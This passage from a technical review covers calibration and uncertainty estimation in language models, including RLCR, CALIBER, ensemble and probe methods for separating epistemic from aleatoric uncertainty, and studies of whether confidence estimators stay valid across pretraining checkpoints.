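| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
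| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the correctness reward, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37, which is also the model's error rate. On the other datasets, its ECE and error rate were both 0.46. One would expect this match if the model's confidence were close to 100% on almost every answer, so the lower ECE on HotpotQA does not necessarily mean better calibration. An AUC of 0.50 shows that the model's confidence no longer helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

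RLCR removed most of the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its doubts lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis. On the other datasets, however, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, so its confidence was still unreliable on unfamiliar tasks.

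A separate classifier, trained on the finished model's answers, did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07, but on the other datasets its ECE was 0.24 and its AUC only 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may generalise better partly because the model has to keep adjusting its stated confidence as it improves. They did not test this explanation separately.

Ma and colleagues are less optimistic about improving accuracy and calibration together. They prove that, for an overconfident model whose confidence is higher on right answers, a training step that improves accuracy tends to worsen calibration. Their method therefore applies the correctness reward to the reasoning and the calibration reward only to the words that state the confidence. Across five mathematics tests, it lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement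 learning, while RLCR's accuracy was 4.3% lower. Damani and colleagues found a smaller accuracy gap in their mathematics runs, where RLCR scored 72.7% and ordinary training scored 72.9%, so the size of the trade-off probably depends on the model and setup.

### Estimates before and after the answer

RLCR trains only an estimate made after the answer. An engineer deciding which tasks to give a half-trained model also needs one made beforehand. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train both, with a different target for each:

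reward before = 1 − (confidence before − share of attempts that succeed)²

reward after = 1 − (confidence after − y)²

The model attempts each question several times, and the share of attempts that succeed is the target for the estimate made before reasoning. This target changes as the model does, rising from 0.25 to 0.75 if the model goes from succeeding on two of eight attempts to six of eight.

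When the researchers trained both estimates and the answers together from the start, the before-answer estimates collapsed to a handful of values early in training and never recovered. The cause was the training algorithm, which adds up each attempt's rewards and compares the total with those of other attempts at the same question. Suppose half the attempts succeed and the before-answer estimates range from 0.88 to 0.92. The rewards for those estimates range only from about 0.82 to 0.86, while the correctness reward is either 0 or 1, so differences between the totals mostly reflect correctness rather than the quality of the before-answer estimate.

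CALIBER solves this by training in two stages. The first rewards only the estimate the model gives before answering and the correct output format, which keeps the estimates varied. The second adds rewards for correct answers and for the confidence the model gives after answering. The first stage took 400 of 500 steps for a model with 7 billion weights and 100 of 500 for one with 30 billion.

The table gives results on held-out mathematics problems. CALIBER's figures are for the after-answer estimate.

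| Training | ECE, 7 billion | AUC, 7 billion | ECE, 30 billion | AUC, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Before-answer estimate only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

The larger model that gave only a before-answer estimate had almost the same ECE as CALIBER, but its AUC was close to chance. It had apparently learned its average success rate but little about individual questions. CALIBER was barely better than RLCR for the larger model on these problems. Finlay and colleagues used the same problems to choose each method's best checkpoint, so all the figures are probably somewhat too favorable.

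The evidence for matching each estimate to its own target is stronger on unfamiliar questions. Swapping the two targets slightly improved the smaller model's ECE on the mathematics problems, but it worsened both models' ECE on all three unfamiliar datasets. Even with the right targets, the CALIBER models were poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. They were right about 5% of the time and had ECEs of 0.30 and 0.40.

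### Recalibrating from the base model

These methods require further training, and ordinary temperature scaling requires graded answers. Developers who have kept the last pretraining checkpoint can instead use that base model's confidence to correct the post-trained model's, without graded answers (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*).

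The base model and the post-trained model answer the same multiple-choice questions, and the program keeps only the questions on which they choose the same answer. The base model's confidence applies to its own answer, so it is a reasonable guide to the post-trained model's accuracy only when the answers match. The program then finds the single number β that brings the post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's.

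Including the other questions makes the post-trained model underconfident. Suppose it gives option A 94% and the other three options 2% each, while the base model prefers B and gives A only 20%. The closest match to the base model then has β = 0, which lowers the confidence in A to 25%, even if post-training has taught the model that A is right. Many such questions would pull β down for the whole dataset.

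For an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights, the method reduced average expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU from 23.7% to 8.6%. Temperature scaling with labels reduced it to 9.8%. The method can also use a base model from a different model family. Using Gemma's base model reduced GPT-4o's ECE on a set of medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

The method depends on the base model being well calibrated on the questions being asked, which is doubtful for step-by-step reasoning. It also assumes that a correction fitted on questions where the models agree will work on questions where they disagree. And like any rescaling, it can't restore information about which answers are right once reinforcement learning has removed it.

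### Guessing in released models

Even after post-training, a model may misjudge what it knows. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions that a model may decline to answer. Its main score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and counts refusals as zero. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right.

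A model can answer more questions correctly than others but be worse at holding back when it doesn't know the answer. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's model was the most accurate of the 40 tested, at 53%, but had a hallucination rate of 88%. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 36% of the questions but had one of the lowest hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

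Even after this improvement, GPT-6 Astra gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on about half of the questions it did not get right. A low rate alone would not prove good self-assessment, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

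## Can an unfinished system tell what it has yet to learn from what cannot be predicted?

A checkpoint that gives an answer a probability of 50% may need more training, or it may face a question that no amount of training can settle. Only the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, gives an engineer a reason to continue a training run. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with two texts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that spreads its probability widely there lacks a fact. "Vänern is" has many good continuations, and even a perfect model would divide its probability among them.

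### Why one probability is not enough

Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 50% for every coin. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) point out in *Experts Don't Cheat* that this can happen for two reasons. The coins may be fair, in which case the model has nothing left to learn, or half may favour heads and half tails, and the model can't tell which are which. The model is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

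Averaging over a large text doesn't solve the problem. For a calibrated model, the average loss is the irreducible part (aleatoric) plus whatever the model fails to extract from the context (epistemic), but nobody knows the irreducible part for ordinary text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it for recent web text by extrapolating from the losses of many models. Their best estimate was 0.317 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but anything from 0.260 to 0.334 was compatible with their data. A model with a loss of 0.40 nats per byte could have anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.14 left to gain. That figure is also an average, so it doesn't show which questions the model could still learn to answer.

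### Comparing several models

The standard method uses an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. If models that fit the training data about equally well disagree on a question, the data have not settled it, and more data might. Entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, turns this into numbers:

entropy H(p) = −Σ p × log₂ p

total uncertainty = H(average of the members' probabilities)

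aleatoric estimate = average of the members' own entropies

epistemic estimate = total uncertainty − aleatoric estimate

Take two members that predict whether a coin will land heads.

| Members' probabilities of heads | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

The averaged prediction is 50% in both rows, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. In the top row, each member is fairly confident but their predictions conflict, so the method attributes 0.53 bits to missing knowledge. In the bottom row, it attributes the full bit to chance. That is correct if the coin is fair, but if the coin is biased and neither member has learned which way, most of the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and the method detects none of it.

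One way to get the members is to build a deep ensemble, in which engineers train each network separately from different random initial weights. Eight members need eight training runs and eight times the computation for every prediction, which is a lot of extra computation for someone who has one partly trained language model.

Dropout sampling needs only one trained network. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units, normally during training to prevent overfitting. If engineers leave it on while the network makes predictions, each pass uses a slightly different network, and the passes serve as ensemble members. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) used 100 passes with a dropout rate of 0.1, so each estimate took 100 times the computation of an ordinary prediction. The epistemic estimate rises with the dropout rate, so its absolute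 level partly depends on the rate engineers choose.

Checkpoints from a single run can also serve as ensemble members. *Rel-UNet* (2025) applies this to a network that outlines kidneys, tumours and cysts in medical scans. The learning rate goes up and down in cycles, and the method averages the predictions of three checkpoints from each cycle. These checkpoints tend to disagree around the borders of the outlined regions. The method requires no extra training, only storage and one prediction per checkpoint. Midway through an ordinary run, however, a later checkpoint may disagree with an earlier one only because it has learned more. Their disagreement then shows what the model learned recently, which may differ from what it still has to learn.

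### Members with a common past

An engineer with a half-trained model could also copy it and continue training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with their small byte-level models. They measured disagreement by how much the loss falls when the members' predictions are pooled, which behaves much like the entropy difference above. Compared with fully independent runs, the copies lost a share of their disagreement that roughly follows

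share lost = 0.857 × (share of training in common)^0.445

| Share of training in common | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 12.5% | 34% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 82% |

The latest copies in the experiment branched off after 62.5% of training, so the last row is an extrapolation. Sharing even the first eighth of training removes a third of the disagreement between copies, so whatever the models learn early tends to stay with all of them.

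LoRA ensembles use even fewer computing resources because they freeze the shared model and train only a small set of additional weights for each member. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues attached these weights to the 62.5% checkpoint, disagreement was another two to four times lower than with full copies. Rewarding members for disagreeing didn't help much either, because it also made each member worse, which largely offset the benefit of the added disagreement.

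They also found that disagreement among independent runs hardly changed once the training budget passed 25 bytes per weight. Further training normally continues to lower the loss well beyond that point, so a steady level of disagreement is a poor guide to how much a run can still improve.

### Agreeing and being wrong

Even independent members of an ensemble can make the same mistake. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate this with a deep ensemble trained on an artificial curve. On the left the curve oscillates rapidly and the data contain almost no noise, while on the right it is simple but noisy. Regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, prevented the networks from learning the oscillations. All the members fitted nearly the same wrong curve on the left, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty there was low. The networks also estimated the noise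 in the data, and this estimate wrongly included their own error.

If every member of an ensemble predicts 0.4 when the true value is 1 and there is no noise, the squared error is 0.36. An ensemble that learns its noise level from these errors will estimate a noise variance of about 0.36. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty will be zero because its members agree, although all of the error is epistemic. Incomplete training probably has much the same effect as regularisation, since networks usually learn simple patterns before complicated ones. The method would then be least reliable early in training, when there is most left to learn.

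Jiménez and colleagues argue that this flaw is fundamental. They list five sources of epistemic uncertainty: a type of model that cannot represent the truth, a training procedure that systematically misses it, the particular sample of data, random choices during training, and differences between training data and later data. An ensemble that varies only the initial weights captures only the uncertainty from random choices. Disagreement between the models is therefore better read as a lower limit on how much they have yet to learn.

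The disagreement within an ensemble also depends on the size of its members. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) examines ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles, such as random forests, which average many decision trees. As each forest grows, the disagreement between forests disappears. The paper suggests that large neural networks may behave similarly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did find less disagreement between larger language models, but the part of the loss that ensembles miss fell faster. Ensembles may therefore capture a growing share of what large models have yet to learn, though that share depends on an uncertain estimate of the irreducible loss.

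### Using a larger model as the answer key

Most language models are single checkpoints, not ensembles. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that with one member, the disagreement is zero by definition, so the formula counts every missing fact as noise. Sampling several answers from that checkpoint doesn't solve this, because answers vary both when the model hasn't learned something and when it can't be predicted.

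Ahdritz and colleagues looked for the difference inside a single model instead. They used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If a small model was uncertain about the next token and a much larger one was not, the token was predictable and the small model's uncertainty was epistemic. If both models were uncertain, the researchers treated the uncertainty as aleatoric.

The Pythia experiments used a small model with 1.4 billion weights and a large one with 12 billion. The researchers kept only tokens on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They labelled a token epistemic if the large model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, and aleatoric if it was close to the small model's. Because the small model's entropy varied so little across these tokens, it was little help in predicting the label. After balancing the two groups, the researchers trained probes to predict the label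 from the small model's activations alone.

The best probe had an AUC of 0.91 on new Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.59 for the small model's entropy. A probe trained and tested on the Pile, a more varied text collection, reached 0.93. So the small model's activations contained information about what was knowable that was missing from its entropy. These scores are high partly because the researchers left out the intermediate cases. Including them lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.85 for a pair of LLaMA models.

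They also repeated the experiment with earlier checkpoints of the small model, training new probes for each one. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear one is a small neural network.

| Pythia step | Linear probe, Wikipedia | Nonlinear probe, Wikipedia | Linear probe, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 18,000 | 0.89 | 0.92 | – |
| 70,000 | 0.76 | 0.87 | – |
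| 143,000 (final) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

After only 6% of the model's training, the linear probe did at least as well on Wikipedia as it did at the end. But this early signal was fragile. The nonlinear probe repeatedly failed to train at step 9,000, and the linear probe, trained on Wikipedia, was barely better than chance on code. Results from different checkpoints are also not strictly comparable, because each checkpoint is uncertain about different tokens. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that a weaker model is uncertain about more obvious facts, which may be easier for a probe to identify.

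These probes need a better model to supply their labels, and a team training the largest model of its kind won't have one. The labels are also imperfect. The large model hasn't learned some facts, so some of the tokens labelled "aleatoric" are knowable, and it may be confident about a passage only because it has memorised it. Most importantly for a training run, a model with 1.4 billion weights may never learn some facts that a model with 12 billion has learned. Labels from a later checkpoint of the same small model would show more directly what it has yet to learn.

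Ahdritz and colleagues tried a second method that requires no larger model. As a hint, they showed the model the text completed with a possible next token, and then showed it the original text again. A model that lacks a fact should copy the hint, while one that has learned that many continuations are possible should not. With LLaMA's 7-billion-weight model, this achieved an AUC of about 0.7, compared with less than 0.6 for entropy. It failed on Pythia, which copied almost everything it was shown. The method could easily fail on early checkpoints too, before a model has learned to use hints selectively.

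### Learning from pairs of answers

The coin problem becomes solvable if the model sees two flips of each coin. Johnson and colleagues train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question, such as labels from two people. The model predicts the first answer, then sees it and predicts the second. A model that already knows the true probabilities learns nothing from the first answer, so if its second prediction changes, it had something left to learn.

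Suppose half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%, and the model can't tell them apart. It gives the first flip a 50% chance of heads. Two heads in a row have a probability of (0.9² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.41, so after one head the chance of another is 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. The epistemic variance is

variance = P(y) × ( P(second answer is y, given that the first was y) − P(y) )

which is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. Its square root is 0.4, exactly the distance between the model's 50% and the true 90% or 10%. For fair coins, the second probability stays at 0.5 and the variance is 0. Johnson and colleagues prove that this works for any model that is calibrated on pairs, even one that has learned very little.

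They tested it on CIFAR-10H, for which more than 50 people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image, so researchers can compare a model's probabilities with the actual share of people who chose each label. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image so that the networks would learn less. A good method's estimate should match the actual squared error next to it.

| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder | Actual error, harder |
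|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| All uncertainty counted as epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Best pair method | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error almost tripled on the harder task, but its estimate of that error didn't change. The pair method's estimate followed the error closely on both versions of the task. These networks had finished training, but on the harder task they are the closest example in this work to a model that has not yet learned enough.

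The pairs method also worked reasonably well for text. A small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number", with early digits appearing more often in training. The confidence score is the probability the model gives a statement, divided by the probability it gives the same statement after seeing it once. Rejecting statements with poor scores left fewer false ones than several other filters that rejected the same share. A calibrated model's score can't exceed 1, but a few malformed statements scored 10,000 or more, so the guarantee did not fully hold in practice.

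The main obstacle is that most passages of ordinary text have only one recorded continuation, so the method doesn't fit standard pretraining. It is more practical in fine-tuning, where developers can ask two people to answer the same question. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the theory to more than two answers per question, while *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) returns to the two-answer case.

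### Why ordinary losses don't reward honest ignorance

An evidential network, like the one in the table, is designed to work with only one answer per question. It outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, so it can express "certainly 50%" or "either 90% or 10%", and it learns this distribution by minimising a loss.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that the losses proposed for this purpose don't encourage a network to report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. In the coin example, both reports give a single flip a 50% chance of heads, so one flip per coin can't show which report is better. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concluded more generally that no loss seems to reward faithful epistemic reports the way the Brier score rewards faithful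 ordinary probabilities. Jiménez and colleagues cite later work in which the strength of regularisation largely determined the reported uncertainty, so only comparisons between inputs were meaningful. A falling evidential estimate during training therefore doesn't prove that the model has less to learn.

In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes a test for any method that outputs a spread of probabilities. Across all inputs that receive the same spread, the variance of the spread should equal the average squared distance between its probabilities and the observed frequency. For example, if an ensemble's two predictions for heads on a coin flip are 0.9 and 0.1, their variance is 0.16, and the ensemble passes if such flips come up heads half the time.

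Passing the test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test uses the average frequency for the whole group. Two members that both predict 0.5 for coins of unknown bias also pass, with a variance of 0, even though they have learned nothing about each coin's bias. Johnson and colleagues' definition compares the estimate with the true probability for each input, so it would reveal this error, but checking it requires repeated answers for each input.

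Dividing uncertainty into two kinds may be too simple for chatbots. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument that the usual definitions contradict each other in open-ended conversation, and instead divides uncertainty into ambiguity in the question, gaps in knowledge and randomness in how the model generates words. If a user asks for the population of "Springfield" without naming a state, a follow-up question will reduce the uncertainty about which town they mean, but more training won't.

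### Tests during training

Few of these methods have a record on models whose training was still under way.

| Method | What it requires | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | One full run per member | Completed runs, including short ones |
| Copies of one checkpoint | Further training for each copy | Copies made partway, compared at the end of training |
| Dropout sampling | Many passes per prediction | A language model in post-training |
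| Checkpoint ensemble | Several saved checkpoints | A medical image network |
| Probe for knowable tokens | A larger model to supply labels | Pythia checkpoints from step 9,000 onwards |
| Pair prediction | Two answers per question | Completed runs, some on deliberately hard tasks |

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used completed runs to study the effect of training budget because, in the public model families, the learning rate is still changing at intermediate checkpoints, which makes their disagreement hard to interpret. The study of atomistic networks, by contrast, followed epistemic estimates through training. Rajendran and LeVine checked their competence estimator on an image network after 1, 5 and 50 epochs and found it fairly well calibrated each time. But their score combines the kinds of uncertainty, and they don't claim that it separates them.

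The Pythia experiment therefore comes closest to what an engineer needs, but it tested whether a larger model had the answer, not whether the same model would learn it. A more direct test would record the model's estimates of epistemic uncertainty for a set of questions at one checkpoint, continue training, and count how many of the answers judged learnable the model then learned.

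## Does a confidence estimator stay valid while the model keeps learning?

Fitting a confidence estimator to an early checkpoint requires graded answers, which take time and money to produce. The estimator is much more useful if it still works a trillion tokens later, after the model has learned many new facts and lost some old ones. Wang and colleagues call this property persistent calibration, meaning that the estimated confidence must change with the model's knowledge, without any new labels. Their September 2026 study is the most direct test of the idea.

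### The checkpoints and the estimators

The study used pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Marin 8B. For Olmo 3, Wang and colleagues trained estimators on checkpoints from 10%, 20% and 30% of pretraining and tested them at 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. For Marin, they trained estimators on the first three public checkpoints (2.7 to 4.8 trillion tokens) and tested them on the last three (11.1 to 12.7 trillion). The questions came from TriviaQA and the quiz show Jeopardy, each supplying about 5,000 for training and another 5,000 for testing.

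Wang and colleagues compared three estimators. Self-consistency needs no training and uses the probability of the model's most probable answer. The early adapter is a LoRA, a small set of added weights, that makes the model state its confidence in an answer as a digit. They trained it on the early checkpoints and attached it unchanged to the later ones. The oracle is the same kind of adapter, trained on graded answers from the test checkpoints. A persistent estimator wouldn't have those labels, so the oracle shows how much the other two could improve.

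A good AUC on the full set of test questions is weak evidence that confidence follows what a model knows now, because a trivial method also achieves one. Wang and colleagues copied an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers to later checkpoints, without looking at the later models or their answers. The copied confidence had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.85. Self-consistency had 0.87 to 0.90, depending on the model and the questions, and seems to have little room to improve, since the oracle had 0.89 to 0.90. Copying works well because early checkpoints already know the common facts and later ones rarely forget them, while many obscure facts stay unknown throughout.

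### Questions on which two checkpoints differ

To remove this effect, Wang and colleagues built knowledge contrast sets, which contain only the questions that one of two checkpoints answers correctly and the other incorrectly. Between 40% and 100% of its pretraining, the smaller Olmo 3 model went from wrong to right on 527 of the 4,960 TriviaQA test questions and from right to wrong on 226, so the contrast set has 753. Both checkpoints get the same question, so a confidence estimate based only on its topic or difficulty will be the same for both and can't show which one is right.

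Selecting questions in this way distorts calibration. Suppose two checkpoints each have an independent 80% chance of being right on every question, and both have a confidence of 0.8. The first is right and the second wrong on 16% of the questions, and the reverse happens on another 16%. Within the contrast set each checkpoint is therefore right half the time, and a confidence of 0.8 looks far too high although it was correct. Wang and colleagues adjust for this by asking how likely each checkpoint is to be the right one, given that exactly one of them is:

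adjusted confidence of checkpoint 1 = p₁(1 − p₂) / [ p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) ]

If the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, the two products are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.44, gives adjusted confidences of about 0.73 and 0.27. Two equal confidences always become 0.5 and 0.5, so copied confidences have an AUC of exactly 0.5 on every contrast set.

The formula treats the two outcomes as independent, but they generally aren't, because the later checkpoint keeps most of the earlier one's answers. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters little when the two answers differ. They also fitted an alternative adjustment to the test data and found the same pattern.

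### Results on the contrast sets

The table gives the AUC on the contrast sets. The "later is right" rule always assigns higher confidence to the later checkpoint, regardless of the question.

| Model and questions | "Later is right" rule | Self-consistency | Early adapter | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.627 | 0.733 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.633 | 0.741 | 0.821 | 0.855 |
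| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.840 |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.735 | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.825 |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.712 | 0.808 | 0.688 | 0.827 |
| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.653 | 0.754 | 0.757 | 0.840 |

The oracle was best in every row. For Marin on Jeopardy, self-consistency almost matched it across all questions (0.886 against 0.890) but was well behind on the contrast set (0.760 against 0.825). The correction curve that had removed nearly all of self-consistency's average calibration error didn't help here.

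Some of the high figures are also due in large part to models improving as they train. Marin's self-consistency on TriviaQA reached 0.823, but the rule that uses only the order of the checkpoints reached 0.783. For the largest model on TriviaQA, the early adapter did worse than the rule.

A second measure removes this advantage. It is the share of contrast-set questions on which the right answer received more confidence than the wrong one, with questions gained and questions lost weighted equally, so the "later is right" rule scores 50%. The next table uses this measure and also tests whether the confidence has to come from the checkpoint that gave the answer. In the "older" columns, an earlier checkpoint rates the later checkpoints' answers.

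| Model and questions | Self-consistency, own | Self-consistency, older | Early adapter, own | Early adapter, older | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 65% | 61% | 67% | 66% | 69% |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 67% | 65% | 74% | 72% | 75% |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 63% | 64% | 61% | 66% | 67% |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 67% | 76% | 70% | 75% | 73% |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 68% | 64% | 64% | 65% | 69% |
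| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 66% | 66% | 70% | 71% | 74% |

Differences of a point or two may be chance, since each contrast set has only about 500 to 800 questions. But the early adapter did better on the answering checkpoint's own weights only for the smaller Olmo 3 model, and only slightly. On Marin's Jeopardy answers, an older checkpoint was a clearly better judge than the checkpoints that gave the answers, and slightly better than the oracle.

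An older checkpoint can judge these answers because it often has some idea of the right one. Wang and colleagues point out that different checkpoints tend to make different mistakes. A third checkpoint that would have answered wrongly may still rate the correct answer as more plausible than another checkpoint's error. A good score on a contrast set can therefore come from knowledge of the subject rather than of what the answering model knows. Only the part of the score that the older checkpoint can't match is good evidence of self-knowledge, and in these results that part is small.

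### Training on several checkpoints

Wang and colleagues attribute the early adapter's failures to the many ways an adapter can be right about a single checkpoint. An adapter can learn which questions a model fails without detecting that a fact is missing, as in their example of France's capital. Training one adapter on several checkpoints at once should discourage this, because the adapter has to fit answers that changed between checkpoints.

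The early adapters above were already trained on three checkpoints each, and in five of the six cases they had a higher AUC on the contrast sets than adapters trained on a single checkpoint. The largest gains were for Marin, from 0.642 to 0.806 on TriviaQA and from 0.562 to 0.759 on Jeopardy. Nearly all of the TriviaQA gain came from giving later checkpoints more confidence overall, since the balanced share barely changed from 61%. On Jeopardy the balanced share rose from 62% to 70%, so the adapters did get better at telling the two answers apart.

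The early adapters trained on several checkpoints also had more graded answers to learn from. The oracle experiments are a fairer comparison because the shared adapter used the same answers as the separate adapters for each checkpoint combined. The shared adapter had a higher balanced share in all six cases, usually by one or two percentage points.

The reason sharing helps is less clear. The shared adapter learns from more answers than each separate adapter does, and has to work with several sets of weights. Wang and colleagues tested these two explanations separately on the smaller Olmo 3 model and concluded that the variety of weights matters most. The balanced share on TriviaQA weakly supports that conclusion. On Jeopardy, however, either more answers or more sets of weights alone gave the same balanced share as the full method, to within a point, so both probably contribute.

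Training the adapters on two candidate answers per question helped on Jeopardy but made little difference on TriviaQA. An adapter trained only on the model's top answer to each question can learn to predict which questions the checkpoint gets right while ignoring the answer itself.

None of these methods solved the problem of a new subject, and labels from the current checkpoint were only slightly more useful than old ones when they came from a different field. When Wang and colleagues applied the adapters to BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the oracle's contrast-set AUC for the smaller Olmo 3 model was 0.69 after training on TriviaQA and 0.65 after training on Jeopardy, compared with 0.68 and 0.64 for the early adapter.

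### External verifiers

If an older checkpoint can judge a newer one's answers, an unrelated model may be able to as well. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have any special knowledge of their own correctness. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions would be correct. When the predictors saw only the question, they did about equally well on either model. When they also saw the answer, Qwen judged both models better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

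Xiao and colleagues then trained a single Qwen3-8B model, which they call a generalized correctness model, on the graded answers of eight models. It judged each model's answers better than a version trained on that model's answers alone. For Gemma 3 27B, the AUC rose from 0.811 to 0.865. They concluded that judging correctness is mostly a general skill, which a model learns from records of success and failure.

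Wang and colleagues ran this verifier on their contrast sets, showing it only the question and the answer. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, it matched the oracle, with AUCs of 0.808 and 0.849 on the two sets of questions. It scored lower than the oracle on the stronger models, with 0.704 against 0.840 for Marin on TriviaQA and 0.727 against 0.827 for the largest Olmo 3. Qwen3-8B also knew fewer of the answers in the stronger models' contrast sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that a fixed verifier can't keep up with a model that keeps improving.

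The AUC exaggerates how far behind the verifier was, because the verifier had no information about which checkpoint had written an answer and so couldn't favour the later one. On the balanced measure, it trailed the oracle by 3 points for Marin on TriviaQA, and it did at least as well as self-consistency in five of the six cases. The argument about improving models is still sound, since a verifier that relies on its own knowledge to recognise right answers will be less useful once the model has more knowledge than it does. But a good external verifier may be the best estimator available for a mid-run checkpoint of a modest model.

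*Masked by Consensus* (2026) gives a reason to expect some private information in a model's own activations. It compared probes that read the answering model's activations with probes that read another model's. On questions where the models disagreed, the probes reading the other model became much worse, while those reading the answering model kept a consistent advantage. Wang and colleagues note that this advantage appeared only in some domains. The test resembles a contrast set, with two models in place of two checkpoints. Its results suggest that Xiao and colleagues may have found so little self-knowledge partly because models succeed and fail on many of the same questions.

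### Forward but not backward

An adapter trained early in pretraining can work nearly as well on the finished model as one trained on that model. Wang and colleagues trained an adapter on the smaller Olmo 3 model at 10% of pretraining, then applied it to the finished base model. Its AUC on all TriviaQA questions was 0.870, compared with 0.885 for an adapter trained on the finished model. The weights had changed a great deal by then, and their cosine similarity was only 0.37 (identical weights would give 1).

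The reverse doesn't hold. At the 10% checkpoint, the adapter from the finished model had an AUC of only 0.671, compared with 0.860 for the early adapter, even though the two were almost equally good on another checkpoint.

Wang and colleagues suggest that features a network develops early tend to persist, so the ones an early adapter uses are still there at the end of training, while a late adapter may depend on features that the early checkpoint never had. To test this, they trained ten adapters with different random seeds on each checkpoint and measured how much the resulting activations varied for the same question. The variation tended to be larger at later checkpoints, in every layer. This fits the idea that later checkpoints have more features an adapter could use, but it could also happen if activations grow larger during training.

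They also tried to build an estimator that would fail on the next checkpoint. They trained one adapter on two checkpoints, with correct labels for the earlier one and random labels for the later. The adapter learned to judge the earlier checkpoint as well as before, while its AUC on the later one generally collapsed. Nothing in ordinary training would push an adapter toward such an extreme case. But the experiment shows that an estimator can do very well on the present checkpoint and still fail on the next. Forward transfer tends to happen, but engineers have to verify it each time.

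### Predicting benchmark scores without generating answers

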